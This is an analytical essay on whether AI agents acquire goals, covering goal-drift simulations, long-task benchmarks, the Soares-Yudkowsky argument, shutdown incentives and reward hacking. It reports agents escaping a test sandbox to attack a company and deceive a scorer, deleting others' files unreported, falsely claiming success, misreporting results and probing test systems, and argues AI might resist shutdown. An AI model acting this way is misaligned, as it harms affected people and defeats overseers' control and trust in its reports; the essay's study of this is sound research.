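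Comparisons between humans and machines should allow both their external supports or allow neither. A person with notebooks, colleagues and a calendar can pursue far longer projects than she could alone in an empty room. It would be unfair to compare her with a program that has no memory beyond its current task, or to credit a program with everything its human supervisors remember for it.

Large groups can achieve over centuries what none of their members planned. Ngo points out that humanity's rise to power over the planet didn't require anyone to plan centuries ahead. Many people extended their own influence a little, by inventing a slightly better tool or exploring slightly further, and others built on what they left. Most of the rise needed only short plans and a way of passing on the results, though a few people do aim at effects centuries away, which evolution never selected their ancestors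 to care about.

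## Language models and the agents built from them

A language model learns from an enormous amount of text, which is how people pass on much of what they know. To predict that text well, the model has to learn something about how people pursue goals, because what a character in a novel does next often depends on what she wants. It could learn this without wanting anything itself, as a biographer can describe an ambition she doesn't share.

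### From predicting words to acting

In the initial training, the network reads part of a passage and gives every possible next word a probability. (Strictly, it works with pieces of words.) Barandiaran and Almendros give the example of "Elephants don't play", which ChatGPT continues with "chess". Training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the word that really came next, which reduces its loss:

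loss = −ln P(next word | words so far)

If the next word is "chess" and the network gave it a probability of 60%, the loss is 0.51. If the network gave it 6%, the loss is 2.81. At this stage the design objective is accurate prediction. The network cannot steer anything, because the passage already exists and no prediction can change how it continues.

A network with only this training may continue a question with more questions, as in a quiz, instead of answering it. Developers therefore train it further by reward. In one common method, group-relative policy optimization, the model attempts the same task several times and training compares the rewards R:

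advantage = (R − average R) / standard deviation of R

Suppose a model tries four times to repair a program and succeeds once, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the successful attempt an advantage of 1.73 and each failure an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes the words in the successful attempt more likely and the words in the others less likely. What the model writes now affects the result, which was not the case in the initial training.

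This method gives every word in an attempt the same credit. When a task takes hundreds of steps, a single pass or fail at the end gives little information about which steps mattered. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, found that researchers often respond by judging the individual steps as well. This can help, but the model may then pursue the intermediate rewards even when doing so makes it worse at the task.

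To turn the model into an agent, developers add a harness, which is software that runs it in a loop:

1. The harness sends the model its instructions, the task and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model writes what to do next, such as a command to search the web or run a program.
3. The harness carries out the command and adds the result to the record.
4. The cycle repeats until the model declares the task finished or reaches a limit.

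The network normally stays the same during a task, so the record has to contain anything the agent has found out or decided. If the record becomes too long for the model to read at once, the harness can summarise it or save notes elsewhere. Chen and colleagues point out that people often confuse the length of a task, the amount of text a model can read at once, and memory that lasts between steps or sessions. For example, a model that can read only a little at a time may complete a long task if its harness summarises well, while one that can read several books at once may retain nothing in its next session.

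### What could hold a goal

If such an agent has a goal, the goal could belong to the network, to the character it plays or to the whole loop. The network is the least convincing candidate, at least after the initial training. The same network can write both a detective who wants to catch a murderer and the murderer who wants to escape, and it would be odd to credit the network with both aims.

Training a language model by reward makes one character, a helpful assistant, its default. The assistant's aims are fairly stable, so they help predict what the model will write. But narrow extra training can disrupt them. For example, one model produced five incompatible descriptions of itself after it was trained to write insecure code.

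The loop can hold a goal more literally, because its instructions contain the assignment and its notes may include a to-do list of unfinished jobs. If someone replaced the network with a different one halfway through the task, the assignment would still be there. An experiment can show whether the new network would pursue it.

In *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, Goldstein and Lederman (2025) approach the subject through interpretationism, which allows us to attribute a desire to a model without locating that desire in the network. The description "it wants to help the user" explains a model's answers about plumbing, tax and poetry, and predicts that the model will change its advice about a leaking pipe if the user mentions that the pipe carries gas. Unlike the rock's utility function, this description is short and could turn out to be false.

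Barandiaran and Almendros reach the opposite conclusion because a language model neither maintains itself nor generates its own norms. They call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton" and a "library-that-talks". In their view, it can carry out tasks that have a purpose without having the purpose itself. But they also warn that people who dismiss language models as mere statistics may overlook the risks and benefits.

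They suggest that a person and a model together can produce what they call "midtended" agency, in which the machine helps to form an intention, not only to carry it out. For example, someone might begin an email to an old colleague with no particular aim, accept a suggested ending that proposes lunch on Friday, and then really intend to have lunch. The intention is their own, but they would not have formed it without the suggestion.

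An interpretationist can accept everything Barandiaran and Almendros report about how language models work and still ascribe desires to the models, because the two accounts set different standards for having a desire. The interpretationist standard is better suited to deciding whether a system steers events toward a goal. But an ascription that fits a model's behavior in ordinary conversations may not fit its behavior in unusual conditions. The most useful evidence therefore comes from experiments in which researchers change one part of an agent, or its situation, and observe whether it still pursues the goal.

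### A rhyme chosen in advance

A model writes one word at a time, but it doesn't necessarily consider only one word at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. After a line ending in "grab it", the model wrote one ending in "rabbit". It could have begun the second line without a plan and looked for a rhyme only at the end.

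The researchers found that it had not. They looked at features, patterns in a network's activations that correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a different line that led up to "green".

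Changing the rhyme word changed the line, which is stronger evidence of planning than reading a plan from activations that the model may not use. The experiments on Leela's chess network gave similar evidence, since disrupting the square of a future move affected the present one. Two possible rhymes were active together, which suggests that the model had alternatives available. This does not show that the model compared the lines they would lead to, so it may not be planning in the full sense. The look-ahead was also only a few words.

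Evidence of longer plans inside language models is weaker. In the maze study with the keys and doors, a probe could sometimes predict several of the model's next moves, but the researchers did not show that the model used this information.

Agents usually write their longer plans down instead. A coding agent such as Claude Code divides a task into subgoals and checks the result before it declares the task finished. A person who keeps her plans in a diary does much the same, and she too can fail to follow them. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may depart from its plan, and that a check at the end may come only after the agent has wasted much of its effort or done something irreversible.

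### Keeping a goal in a trading simulation

Arike and colleagues (2025) built a simulation to measure goal drift, the gradual departure from an assigned goal. An agent manages a share portfolio for a fictional company over many steps. It is told either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions, and the available shares make it impossible to do both. It also receives news and messages from stakeholders that put pressure on it to pursue the other goal. Every model they tested drifted to some extent, and they attributed this mainly to the models' tendency to continue patterns in the preceding text.

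Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They measured drift at each step as:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in shares that fit the goal − money in shares that don't) / total budget

If an agent has 80% of its budget in shares that fit the goal and 20% in shares that don't, its drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. Drift is 0 if the whole budget fits the goal and 1 if none of it does. Since the formula uses only the present portfolio, an agent that corrects its mistakes can return to a drift of 0.

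Each model first had to maximise profit for 30 steps under pressure to reduce emissions. GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, drifted, but all the newer models showed little or no drift. Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models a record of 30 steps in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had them continue for ten more. The instructions were still to maximise profit, so a model that followed them would have sold the unsuitable shares.

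In another test, a model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers changed its original instructions to make minimising emissions the goal. The model inherited only its own record, which was full of decisions that had been right under the old instructions.

| Model | Under pressure alone | After taking over from GPT-4o-mini | After its instructions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | No drift | Consistently returned to the goal | Adopted the new goal |
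| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | No drift | Usually recognised the goal but pursued it imperfectly | Adopted the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | No drift | Usually recognised the goal but pursued it imperfectly | Mostly adopted the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | No drift | Continued to drift | Adopted the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning | No drift | Drifted to some extent | Kept to the old goal |
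| Qwen3-235B | No drift | Continued to drift | Kept to the old goal |

The newer models have therefore overcome the original failure, but most of them succeed only when the record of earlier steps is clean. Qwen3-235B, for example, reliably pursued profit when its own earlier steps had done so, but stopped when the record showed another agent doing something else. The test under pressure, taken alone, would suggest a firm commitment to profit, but a tendency to continue as the record began explains the results at least as well.

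GPT-5.1 passes a much harder test, because it pursued the goal in its instructions whether or not the record supported that goal. Menon and colleagues point out that resistance to drift can be dangerous, since an agent that holds firmly to a bad goal may be hard to correct. In this simulation, however, GPT-5.1 resisted pressure from news and stakeholders but accepted a change in its instructions, which suggests that an agent can resist drift without resisting correction.

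### A subgoal that should have ended

Menon and colleagues also tested whether agents would drop a subgoal once it had served its purpose. They instructed each agent to reduce emissions past a threshold, then return at once to maximising profit. They did not tell the agent when it had passed the threshold, so it had to notice this itself.

Newer models consistently recognised the change of goal after a phase of 32 steps, and most then had low drift. Qwen3-235B and both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised the new goal but did not pursue it fully. In another test, models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had continued with the old goal for ten steps after the switch. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten more steps. The others put new money into profitable shares but did not sell the low-emission shares they already held.

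The models changed what they bought but kept the low-emission shares they already held, as people sometimes do when they change their investment strategy. This does not fit neatly into the earlier distinction between a subgoal and a habit. A model acting purely from habit would have gone on buying low-emission shares, while one that had completely dropped the subgoal would have sold them.

Misunderstanding explains only part of the apparent drift. The instructions from the earlier experiment did not make clear that agents had to reinvest the money in shares they already held. When Menon and colleagues stated this explicitly, GPT-5-mini went from following the goal imperfectly to following it consistently, but most other models improved slightly or not at all.

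A general tendency to obey instructions does not explain the results either. In a separate test, the agent's original instructions were to maximise profit, and a user then told it to minimise emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the original instructions in every run. Qwen3-235B followed them next most often, although it drifted easily elsewhere, while Gemini 2.5 Flash usually followed the user. But following a user's later message is not obviously drift, since people often change their minds about what they want.

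The researchers also simulated a hospital emergency room, where the agent's assigned goal was to treat insured patients first. Messages from the administration and the deaths of critically ill patients put pressure on the agent to go by medical need instead. The researchers measured drift as the share of patient pairs in the wrong order, and found that the effect of an inherited record depended heavily on the setting. A decent person might refuse the assigned goal, so an agent that departs from it may be acting on another value that it holds quite steadily.

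### Running a business for months

The trading simulation lasts only a few dozen steps, whereas *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had agents run a vending machine for months of simulated time. An agent started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, and had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and collect the takings. Each job was easy, but continuing to do all of them was difficult.

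Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of about $2,200, compared with about $840 for the one person who tried the task. But in its worst run it sold nothing and ended with less money than it started with. Agents forgot orders or assumed goods had arrived before they had, and then seldom recovered. One decided its business had closed, saw that it was still being charged the daily fee, and tried to report a crime to the FBI. These breakdowns did not tend to begin when the agent's record became too long to read at once, so lack of memory space was probably not the main cause.

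In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had made an average of about $5,500 over a simulated year in a revised version of the test. The new rules prevent a direct comparison with earlier results, but an average this high suggests that complete collapses had become less common.

A newer test, described in EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), required agents to work through nine-hour office days with changing responsibilities, following the organisation's rules without constant direction. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the other 16 models completed fewer than 20%. The best agents can therefore handle a whole day of changing duties, but not reliably. The completion rates do not show whether an agent that failed had forgotten a duty, broken a rule or lacked the necessary skill.

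### The best agents on Epoch AI's own work

In an October test, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders used the standards they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. This does not mean they could do 65% of the jobs, because Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task if a person had submitted it, and the models may have met mostly the easier criteria.

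The mistakes that Hong and colleagues describe are mostly failures of judgment. In a small experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while a human designer made a simple one. The models generally did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended work.

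Neither model had given up or forgotten its assignment. GPT-6 Astra completed the experiment but did not identify its own settings as the cause of the result. Telling it to keep working might not have helped, because it could have spent the extra time building on the mistake.

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's index of general capabilities, but both were among the six models that fell short of the standard for employees in Hong's November test. Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on the index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). So even the most capable model that Epoch has measured, from a generation that can finish some week-long tasks in METR's tests, can be unable to take over an ordinary research job.

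The gap is closing on some tasks. Epoch removed the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt, and the staff now partly automate that step. Scores on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often agents complete freelance projects to a standard that a paying client would accept, have also risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the best agent's success rate as 2.5% when the index began and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, which still failed about five projects in six.

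### Giving up, losing track and lacking the skill

An agent that leaves a task unfinished may have stopped trying, lost track of its progress, or reached something it could not do. Cai and colleagues designed their PushBench tests to distinguish these causes. Each item is easy to find, such as a file that fits a description, so if an agent can find ten valid items but not a hundred, the difficulty of the items is probably not the reason.

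A lower success rate on longer lists does not by itself show that an agent tires. An agent with a constant 1% chance of stopping after each item would complete 61% of lists of 50 items but only 37% of lists of 100. Claude Code and Codex CLI succeeded in three of nine attempts with 100 items, which is close to 37%.

Cai and colleagues changed the harness while keeping the model and tasks the same. One version did not let the agent stop until it had enough valid items. Success still fell sharply on longer lists, which suggests that giving up was not the main problem. Instead, agents used up their limited steps resubmitting items. In one set-up, about two thirds of GPT-5.4's submissions were duplicates.

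Another version also kept a record of the items the agent had submitted and the pages it had searched. It removed duplicates and moved a repeated search on to the next unseen page. Success rose to between 69% and 78%, whereas GPT-5.4 had reached at most 31% with the ordinary harness. With the record, the much weaker GPT-4.1 mini succeeded 72% of the time, almost as often as GPT-5.4, so it had evidently already been able to find the items.

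So the main problem in these tests was losing track. But the improved harness did some of the searching itself, so its success does not measure persistence alone. On a harder set of tasks, where agents had to make small edits and pass a check each time, a similar harness succeeded in only 25% to 50% of cases. The ordinary harness and the one that only prevented early stopping never succeeded.

Agents may also stop because they wrongly believe they have finished. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* covers office tasks that involve several applications. In one analysis, GPT-5.4 agents reported success in 84% of the tasks they failed, Claude Opus agents in 72% and Gemini agents in 91%. Such agents lack a reliable check on their own work, although an observer might blame a lack of persistence.

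Shen and colleagues describe another way agents lose track, in which they keep pursuing a subgoal at the expense of the overall goal. In one example, an agent identified the actress it needed to answer a question in its first search, but made three more searches about the same film instead of moving on. In another, several agents worked together, and the one responsible for checking answers kept rejecting answers that were already good enough.

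Shen and colleagues' remedy is to leave the agent unchanged and add a second model, a supervisor, that watches the agent and occasionally redirects it. At each step, the supervisor quickly estimates whether an intervention would change the outcome. It reasons about what to tell the agent only if intervening seems worthwhile. Over seven sets of questions, an untrained supervisor raised the score by 1.84 points. After training by reward, it raised the score by 6.66 points with an average of less than one intervention per task, and by 17.11 points when it intervened as often as possible.

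The gain shows that the agent could have done better with the abilities it had if someone had directed them well. It does not show how much better, because the supervisor may also have contributed ideas about how to answer the questions. An untrained supervisor helped little, which suggests that keeping track of an overall goal is itself a skill. If so, capability and persistence cannot be cleanly separated. An agent must be able to remember what it has done, notice when a subgoal has served its purpose and check whether it has finished, and an agent that is poor at any of these looks uncommitted to an observer.

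This also affects whether the goal belongs to the network or to the larger system. As with Ana and her running group, the question is what repairs the pursuit when part of it fails. GPT-5.1 restored the assigned goal by itself when it inherited a bad portfolio. In PushBench the harness did much of the repairing, and in Shen and colleagues' experiment the supervisor did. In those two cases the whole loop pursues the goal reliably, and less of that reliability comes from the network alone.

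Chen and colleagues conclude that the harness, rather than the model, often limits how long a task an agent can complete, and that nobody yet has a general way to separate their contributions. For example, the Center for AI Safety's recent tests on freelance work used a stronger harness for the newer models than before, so the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% combines improvements in the models and the harness.

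## Whether skill at long tasks brings goals of its own

Agents can now finish some tasks that would take a person a working week. Some AI safety researchers expect this skill to bring goals with it. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, argued that an AI's weakness at long tasks and its apparent lack of desires are "more-or-less the same fact", so that an AI which overcomes the weakness will also start to want things. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky develop the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement. It has five premises:

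1. Long tasks run into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. To get past them, a system has to choose actions by whether they lead to the end.
3. A system that does this reliably wants the end, in a behavioural sense.
4. Training on long tasks favours systems that do this.
5. The disposition extends beyond the task that people assigned.

Saying that a system "wants" something implies nothing here about whether it has feelings. Soares remarks that nobody would say a blender wants to blend apples. But if the blender spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start to say it has goals.

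Suppose an agent has to move a company's website to a new server by Friday, but the password has expired and the new disk is too small. A fixed script would stop at the first error, but an agent that keeps working out how to complete the move can request a new password and look for files to compress.

Nobody could write all these responses down in advance. If a job has 20 points at which any of three things may happen, a complete plan needs 3²⁰ branches, or about 3.5 billion. An agent that decides as it goes only has to handle the 20 things that happen. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *The Road to Wanting*, compare a driver who has memorised a list of turns with one who has learned the street map and can find a route between any two points. They treat the difference as one of degree. A thermostat whose thermometer sticks at a low reading will run the heating forever, while a beaver whose twigs keep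 breaking can probably learn to fetch a different kind, though they say they are guessing about beavers.

Some evidence suggests that adaptability and skill at longer tasks go together. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports that agents' scores on a simple test of adaptability correlated at 0.95 with their scores on SWE-bench, a set of software repairs. The result is preliminary, and more capable models may just do better on both.

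### Splitting the work or approving each step

Eric Drexler proposed avoiding the first premise by dividing work among many narrow AI services. One service could copy the website's files and another could check its links, while a person decided what to do next, so no service would have to pursue the whole move. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review: Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler accepts that somebody will eventually build a general agent, but hopes that people will by then have enough powerful services to help contain it.

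When a project is divided among AI services, as Drexler proposes, someone still has to notice unexpected problems, such as a disk that is too small, and reassign the jobs. If a person does this, the project moves at that person's speed. If another AI does it, that AI is choosing actions by whether they help complete the project, and using the services as tools. Drexler's proposal therefore works as long as people keep the coordinating role, but as the services get faster, waiting for people takes up a larger share of the project's time.

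Another proposal lets one AI do the whole job but changes what training rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step earns credit for everything good that follows from it. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) proposed a method called MONA, in which each step earns only

immediate reward + an overseer's approval of the step

MONA amounts to setting the discount factor to 0 and relying on the overseer to look ahead. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests, because its program would then pass. With MONA, the model's reward for writing the tests did not depend on whether its program later passed them, so it had no incentive to make them easy and did not learn to do so.

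A model trained this way could contribute to a project lasting months while aiming only at the overseer's approval of its next step. If the overseer can recognise good steps, this is a counterexample to the second premise. But the model gets no reward for a step that looks pointless and proves useful a month later, so the method loses some of the unexpected solutions that make reinforcement learning attractive. Experiments would have to show how much this reduces performance on long tasks, and the size of the reduction largely determines whether companies would accept the method.

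### What coherence theorems add

An older argument for a similar conclusion does not involve long tasks. Suppose an agent prefers a holiday in Rome to one in Paris, Paris to Oslo, and Oslo to Rome, and will pay $1 for each improvement. It starts with Rome, pays to get Oslo, pays again to get Paris, and pays a third time to get Rome back, so it has lost $3 and gained nothing. According to coherence theorems, an agent whose preferences avoid such loops, and meet a few further conditions, acts as though it maximised expected utility. Some people inferred that very capable AI systems would pursue goals, since they would not waste resources like this.

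Shah's triviality objection applies here too. The traveller may enjoy swapping holidays, in which case the $3 was well spent. AI Impacts replied that coherence arguments still imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. An agent that values its money and notices that its preferences waste money has a reason to change those preferences. This is right, but it applies only to an agent that already cares about some outcome, so the theorems cannot show that a capable system will care about one.

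Shah's objection is much weaker against Soares's argument, which doesn't rely on the theorems. The task itself specifies an outcome, a working website on the new server, and very few kinds of behaviour produce it.

### Goals that change with the instructions

The third premise is partly a definition. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, objects that talk of this kind puts a metaphor in place of a mechanism. Soares could reply that his sense of "want" leads to testable predictions. For example, an agent that wants to move the website will look for another way when the first one fails.

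The definition causes more trouble when someone changes the request. An agent that can work out how to move a website can also work out how to keep it where it is. If it will do either on request, its user controls what it wants, and there is little reason to fear that it will resist the change. GPT-5.1 behaved this way in the trading simulation, where it resisted pressure to drop its goal but accepted new instructions. The argument that such agents are dangerous requires them to keep wanting the same thing after their instructions change, and skill at long tasks does not by itself imply that they will.

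Soares expects such wants because an AI rewarded for pursuing one goal may learn a different one. Aliens who watched early humans might have concluded that people wanted to pass on as many genes as possible. The invention of birth control showed that people had instead wanted things like good meals and admiring friends, which used to lead to descendants. Soares thinks an AI's real aims will be a complicated mix of things that went along with success in training. The program that ran past the coin to the end of the level is an example, although its aim, if it had one, was very simple.

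### Whether training selects for agency

Ngo regards agency as a set of abilities that a system acquires only if its training develops them, not as an automatic result of intelligence. He can imagine language models that answer questions no human can but have none of the six abilities on his list. The human visual system is a partial precedent, since it does very sophisticated processing without being goal-directed itself. He also cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find hard is often easy for AI and vice versa. If it holds here, scientific reasoning could be easier to build than goals and desires.

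In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) argues that people's expectations about AI come from having known only intelligences that evolved biologically. Evolution favored a drive to survive, since animals that made no effort to stay alive left few descendants, but training does not penalize a language model for stopping after it answers a question.

But Ngo also gave reasons to expect developers to select for agency. Systems that consider the long-term effects of their actions do better in complex environments, and the broader a system's job, the more useful it is for the system to find its own way of doing it. Developers now reward models for completing tasks with many steps. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, add that when AIs have acted a bit lazy, the companies have retrained them to push harder. So although Ngo's claim that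 agency needs selection is a good reason to think companies could build capable systems with little agency, it gives little reason to expect them to do so.

A critical review posted under Soares's essay argues that people who worry about AI are reassured that language models don't try hard to reach distant goals, while investors who want an AI to run a company see this as a fault to correct. If the investors get a model that does try hard to reach such goals, the people who worry lose that reassurance.

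### Survival and resources

The fifth premise turns a useful disposition into a danger. It usually relies on instrumental convergence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis that some subgoals help with a very wide range of final goals. Two examples are staying in operation and acquiring resources, which make most projects easier to complete. An AI would not need a survival instinct to resist being switched off, because the person trying to shut it down would be, in Soares's terms, one more obstacle.

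How much a goal gains from survival depends on how far ahead it lies. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that someone shuts an agent down:

| Time until the goal is reached | Chance of a shutdown before then |
|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 0.007% |
| One day | 1% |
| One month | 26% |
| One year | 97% |

An agent that needs ten more minutes to finish a task gains almost nothing by preventing a shutdown, so even a small risk or drawback outweighs the benefit. An agent that needs a year will almost certainly fail unless it prevents a shutdown or arranges for someone else to continue. The incentive depends on how far into the future the agent's goals extend, rather than on how long its task takes. An agent that can move a website in ten minutes has a reason to keep running for ten years if its goal is for the site to still work then.

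How many resources an agent has reason to seek depends on the size of its goal. Someone devoted to one bonsai tree has a reason to stay healthy but no use for vast amounts of land. This is why Ngo limits the argument to systems that pursue large-scale goals to extremes.

Even when power would help an agent achieve a large goal, the agent may not seek it. Money would help with nearly every human project, but few people rob banks to get it. Getting power also takes effort and resources, carries risks, and may be ruled out by the agent's other aims. *Investigating the Role of Agency in AI X-Risk*, a review of these arguments, concludes that instrumental convergence may hold only weakly, or may not apply to the goals that advanced AI is likely to have.

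### A coffee, but not at any cost

Ngo's example of the person who orders one coffee instead of ten shows how someone can pursue a goal without taking it to extremes. Even if nine extra orders would raise her chance of getting a coffee by one percentage point and money didn't matter, she probably wouldn't think of placing them, because her goal is to get a coffee in the ordinary way, not to maximise the probability of having one. If getting it somehow required world peace, she would go without the coffee.

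An AI's goals could have similar limits. Ngo imagines training an AI on maths problems in a setting where it can only think about them and has no opportunity to seize more computers. It might learn the goal of solving problems by any means, or only by thinking. The AI would earn the same reward in training with either goal. Ngo finds the limited goal more natural for a specific task, but he is unsure which one the AI would learn. He also notes that people's goals have grown far beyond those of their early ancestors.

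Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such limits would last in a much more capable system. They say that many people who seem lazy lack only a way to get a great deal for very little effort. A lazy person who could easily create servants smarter and more driven than himself might well do so, and the servants would not be lazy. Similarly, an AI that wanted to do as little as possible could satisfy that preference by starting another program that worked without limit. They argue in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* that it is simpler and more stable for a planner to push the world in one direction than to push only so far and avoid creating anything that pushes harder.

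The point about servants is a good one, because limiting an agent's effort does not necessarily limit its effects. A safe agent would need limits on what it causes, including through other agents. The claim about simplicity is harder to assess. Yudkowsky and Soares describe it as a recurring lesson of research on the problem, but language models learn goals from human descriptions, which nearly always carry unstated limits. A model that understands "move the website by Friday" also understands that it should not break into a supplier's computers to do it. But the model may still break that limit when it gets in the way of the task.

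The reviewer of Soares's essay suggests another possibility, that an AI could want both to finish its task and to act with integrity, and put integrity first when the two conflict. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) offer some support in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They rewarded a model for beneficial traits in realistic situations and found improvements on dozens of tests, including in areas the training did not cover. The gains persisted when people tried to undermine them. So a disposition can extend beyond the tasks that produced it, as the fifth premise requires, but that disposition may be desirable.

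### How often agents cheat

If training on long tasks produces agents that pursue the wrong ends, one early sign should be reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies a check without doing the job properly. In one serious case, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. The agents treated their isolation as an obstacle, much as Soares predicted, but their aim was a good score on the assigned test.

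The security company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* records how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this. The table gives some of the results:

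| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The individual figures are imprecise. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance cannot explain the difference between the top and bottom of the table.

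Greater capability does not always bring more cheating. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 lead Epoch AI's index of general capabilities, yet their cheating rates are among the lowest. More capable models do not always cheat less either, since Grok 4.7 cheated more often than any of the four open-weight models in the comparison, whose rates ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%. The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, which suggests that a developer's training methods matter a great deal.

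The rates say much less about goals. An agent cheats only if it finds a way to cheat and then takes it:

P(cheats) = P(finds a way) × P(takes it, having found one)

Gray Swan's figure alone does not distinguish a capable, restrained model from a less capable one that usually cheats when it can. A model that finds a way to cheat in 80% of runs and takes it 5% of the time cheats in 4% of runs, and so does a model that finds a way in 5% of runs and takes it 80% of the time. The second model would cheat much more often if it became more capable.

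A low rate may also mean that the agent had no need to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. Thaman suggests that training suppresses cheating only while the model can find an honest solution. If so, low rates on ordinary tasks may not hold on the long, difficult ones that the argument concerns. Making the tasks' environment more secure removed 87.7% of the cheating without reducing success, but this does not show that the models had stopped looking for shortcuts.

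A high rate is ambiguous too. The agent that deleted another team's file may have been pursuing free space regardless of the rules, or it may not have checked who was using the file. A test for a proxy goal would block the shortcut and see whether the agent looked for another. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran a similar test, giving 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but it also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the system that ran the test.

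That change looks like a search for another route, which we would expect from an agent with a goal. But it could also have happened without any model changing its method, if the models that searched the web obeyed the warning and the ones that probed the system did not. Comparing each model's methods before and after the warning would help show which explanation is right.

Other evidence suggests that much cheating is imitation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, which could see a record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated on their own did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a neighbour that cheated also cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. If the agents cheated because of a fixed desire for a high score, their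 cheating would not depend so heavily on what their neighbours did. But the effect outlasted the original task. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had seen only an empty record.

### Testing what a model is after

Cheating rates don't show what an agent was trying to achieve. A model that aims to do its job and one that aims for a high score behave identically whenever the score rewards doing the job. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two aims by training a model on invented documents, which led it to believe that what its grader rewards conflicts with what users or developers want. For example, the documents might claim that graders prefer long answers while users prefer short ones. They then measured how often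 the model did what each party wanted.

They applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a training run that aimed only at capability, with no safety training. They found that reward-seeking can increase during such training, and that the resulting models may act against their developers' intentions when they believe this will earn more reward. This is better evidence for the fourth premise than any cheating rate, because they varied the supposed goal and observed whether behaviour followed it. It also supports Soares's claim that a model can learn to pursue something other than what its developers intended.

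The study does not rule out that safety training could reverse the effect. Apollo Research, where several of the study's researchers work, asks whether visible misbehaviour has recently fallen because models are becoming aligned or because they are getting better at doing whatever they believe the grader rewards. Gray Swan's low figures fit both explanations. Repeating the experiment on released models such as GPT-6.2 Astra would be more informative than another count of how often they cheat.

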